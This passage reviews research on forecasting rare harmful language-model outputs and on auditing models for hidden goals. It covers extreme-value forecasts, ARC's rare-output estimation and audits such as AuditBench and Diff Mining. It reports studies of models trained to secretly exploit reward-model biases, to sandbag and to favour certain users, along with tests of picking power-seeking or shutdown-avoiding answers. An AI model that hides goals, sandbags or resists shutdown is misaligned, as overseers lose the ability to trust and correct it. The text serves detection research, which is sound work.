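3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between them and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme-value theory, which deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect a straight line at the top end.
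4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the top 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 1 in 1,000,000, and the top 0.1% have at least 1 in 10,000. Then −log p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, which is two-thirds of its earlier value. The worst of 10,000 prompts should therefore have a probability of about 0.002, the worst of 100,000 about 0.017, and the worst of 1,000,000 about 0.065.

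Jones and colleagues tested the method on attempts to get Claude models to give dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, using up to 100,000 prompts for each. They used tests with 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

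A second experiment is closer to a search for hidden goals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received different instructions about its job and personality, then answered multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that answer were off by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, highlights these figures. But forecasts are most useful when the small test hasn't yet produced a probability above 0.5, and in those cases the advantage was much smaller, with errors of 0.14 compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

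Jones and colleagues acknowledge that ten scores are few enough for chance to affect the forecast, and that they didn't study changes in the kinds of prompts people send. They also forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. For hidden goals, the main limitation is probably that the method only works if the riskiest prompts in a small test are milder versions of the riskiest ones in a large test. If a behavior has a specific trigger that no test prompt resembles, the forecast won't reveal it.

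### Estimating rare outputs from inside the model

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, wants to estimate such probabilities without having to see the behavior. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, started with a small version of the problem. They estimated how often language models with one, two or four layers, given random text, would pick a particular token as their top choice. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, which were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only the equivalent of 65,536 runs, so simple counting would nearly always return zero.

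Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws more samples from inputs that favor the target token. Another method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, takes the activations just before the model outputs a token, splits each set into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that produce the target token.

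Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by the decomposition method. Fitting a normal curve was barely more accurate than giving the same answer for every token. But importance sampling works only if it can find inputs that produce the target. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that gives a particular code is practically impossible, but it is easy to estimate the code's probability by treating the codes as random.

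Wu and Hilton would like to apply such methods to models that behave well only during training. An auditor would choose a distribution of inputs broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything the model might encounter after release, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic action. Their experiments are much simpler than such an audit, because the behavior is a single output token and the input tokens are drawn independently.

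Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same problem to test a method that resembles copying the surviving walkers in the corridor. The method keeps a population of activations and, in each round, replaces those furthest from producing the target token with altered copies of the rest. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat the decomposition method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the decomposition method could do better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor looking for catastrophic behavior may prefer overestimates, though they cause more false alarms.

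*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by one of ARC's researchers, describes ARC's larger plan, which is to stop relying on samples of the model's behavior and never assume that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. ARC would watch a model during training, record the structure that training adds, use it to estimate the probability of catastrophe from the weights, and then train the model to lower that estimate.

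The researcher illustrates this with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If 1,000 of these numbers have an average score of 0.02, the estimate from sampling is 0.02 for all of them. ARC's kind of estimate is made by presuming that the unchecked scores cancel out, so the sum of the 1,000 known scores is divided by 2³⁰, which gives about 0.00000002. If this is badly wrong, ARC expects there to be a structural reason that could be used to improve the estimate.

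ARC has made progress on simple networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that estimates the average output of a wide network with random weights more efficiently than running it on samples. But a network with random weights has no hidden goal. For trained networks, the agenda's author says that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate. ARC has also spent little time on realistic inputs or on deciding what the model should be aligned to. Developers can't yet use the agenda to test their models.

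### What found the goal in audits

Some researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and then ask others to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit biases in reward models and to keep this secret. All 52 biases were fictional. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes, even where it doesn't belong. Teams who didn't know the goal then investigated the model.

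Three of the four teams found the hidden goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without access failed. The paper lists the techniques as behavioral tests, interpretability tools and analysis of training data, so a statistical comparison with a reference model seems to have played little or no part.

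Later work suggests that such a comparison would have helped. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) examined an open copy of this model, built on Llama 3.3 70B. They ran the copy and the original Llama model on ordinary web text and recorded which tokens the copy had become more likely to write. Their recommended settings use the first 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts. The method lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, then counts how often each token appears across the lists.

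The top four tokens were variants of "AI", with "Kotlin" (a programming language) fifth and "chocolate" eighth. Kocher and colleagues matched tokens to at least a third of the 52 biases. Spanish or multilingual text brought out color words, which match a bias about answers in Spanish, while math problems brought out a bias about writing probabilities as odds.

This is the clearest case in which a departure from a reference model points to a hidden goal. The method works partly because it uses the model's probabilities, so the model doesn't have to write a particular word before a change can be detected. Suppose training raises a token's probability from one in a billion to one in 10 million. By the Chernoff–Stein formula, detecting this from the model's writing would take about 19 million tokens. Comparing the probabilities directly shows the hundredfold increase immediately.

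The list shows the subject of the training more clearly than the model's goal. An auditor couldn't tell from "Kotlin" that the model expects reward models to penalize a certain feature of Kotlin code, and a harmless model trained on Kotlin manuals might produce the same token. Comparing the model with controls like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues would help to distinguish these cases. The auditor could also treat each token as a candidate goal and test it on new conversations.

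*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) uses a panel of reference models instead of one. It looks for activity in the suspect model that the panel's activity can't account for. In two models, this pointed to three planted goals: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's astronomy and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Features related to the planted goal were on average 5 to 22 times as active in conversations that showed the goal as in controls. However, the researchers had to know which conversations showed the goal, so an auditor who doesn't know the goal would first have to find them.

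Comparing only what two models write can easily reveal the wrong difference. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, a 2026 comparison of such methods, one model had learned to assume that its user was a woman. Neither method detected this. Both reported that the model's answers had become shorter, less detailed and sometimes repetitive, which was true but a side effect of training.

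Sheshadri and colleagues ran the largest of these audits, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or subtly favoring Russia's interests. The models rarely admit to the behavior when asked. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated them. It could talk to each model and use one extra tool or set of tools. It made 16 attempts per model with each tool or set. Each attempt ended with ten guesses about the hidden behavior and succeeded if any of them was right.

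With conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool had a second language model write many varied openings, which the suspect model then continued as plain text. Tools that examine the model's internals helped with some models but not others. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models, averaging 51.3% for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest.

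None of the tools compared the suspect model with a reference model. Several successes came from traces of the training data, as in the audit by Marks and colleagues. One hidden behavior was giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. When the suspect model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then claimed to work at different AI companies and found that the model favored Anthropic employees.

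These results are hard to turn into a detection rate for real models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which describes a search for models that deliberately underperform, says its exercise gives no quantitative guarantees because it had ten models and one team of auditors. The 56 models of Sheshadri and colleagues allow many more repetitions, but all of them have a hidden behavior, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would accuse a harmless model. To measure that, researchers would have to include similarly trained models that have no hidden behavior.
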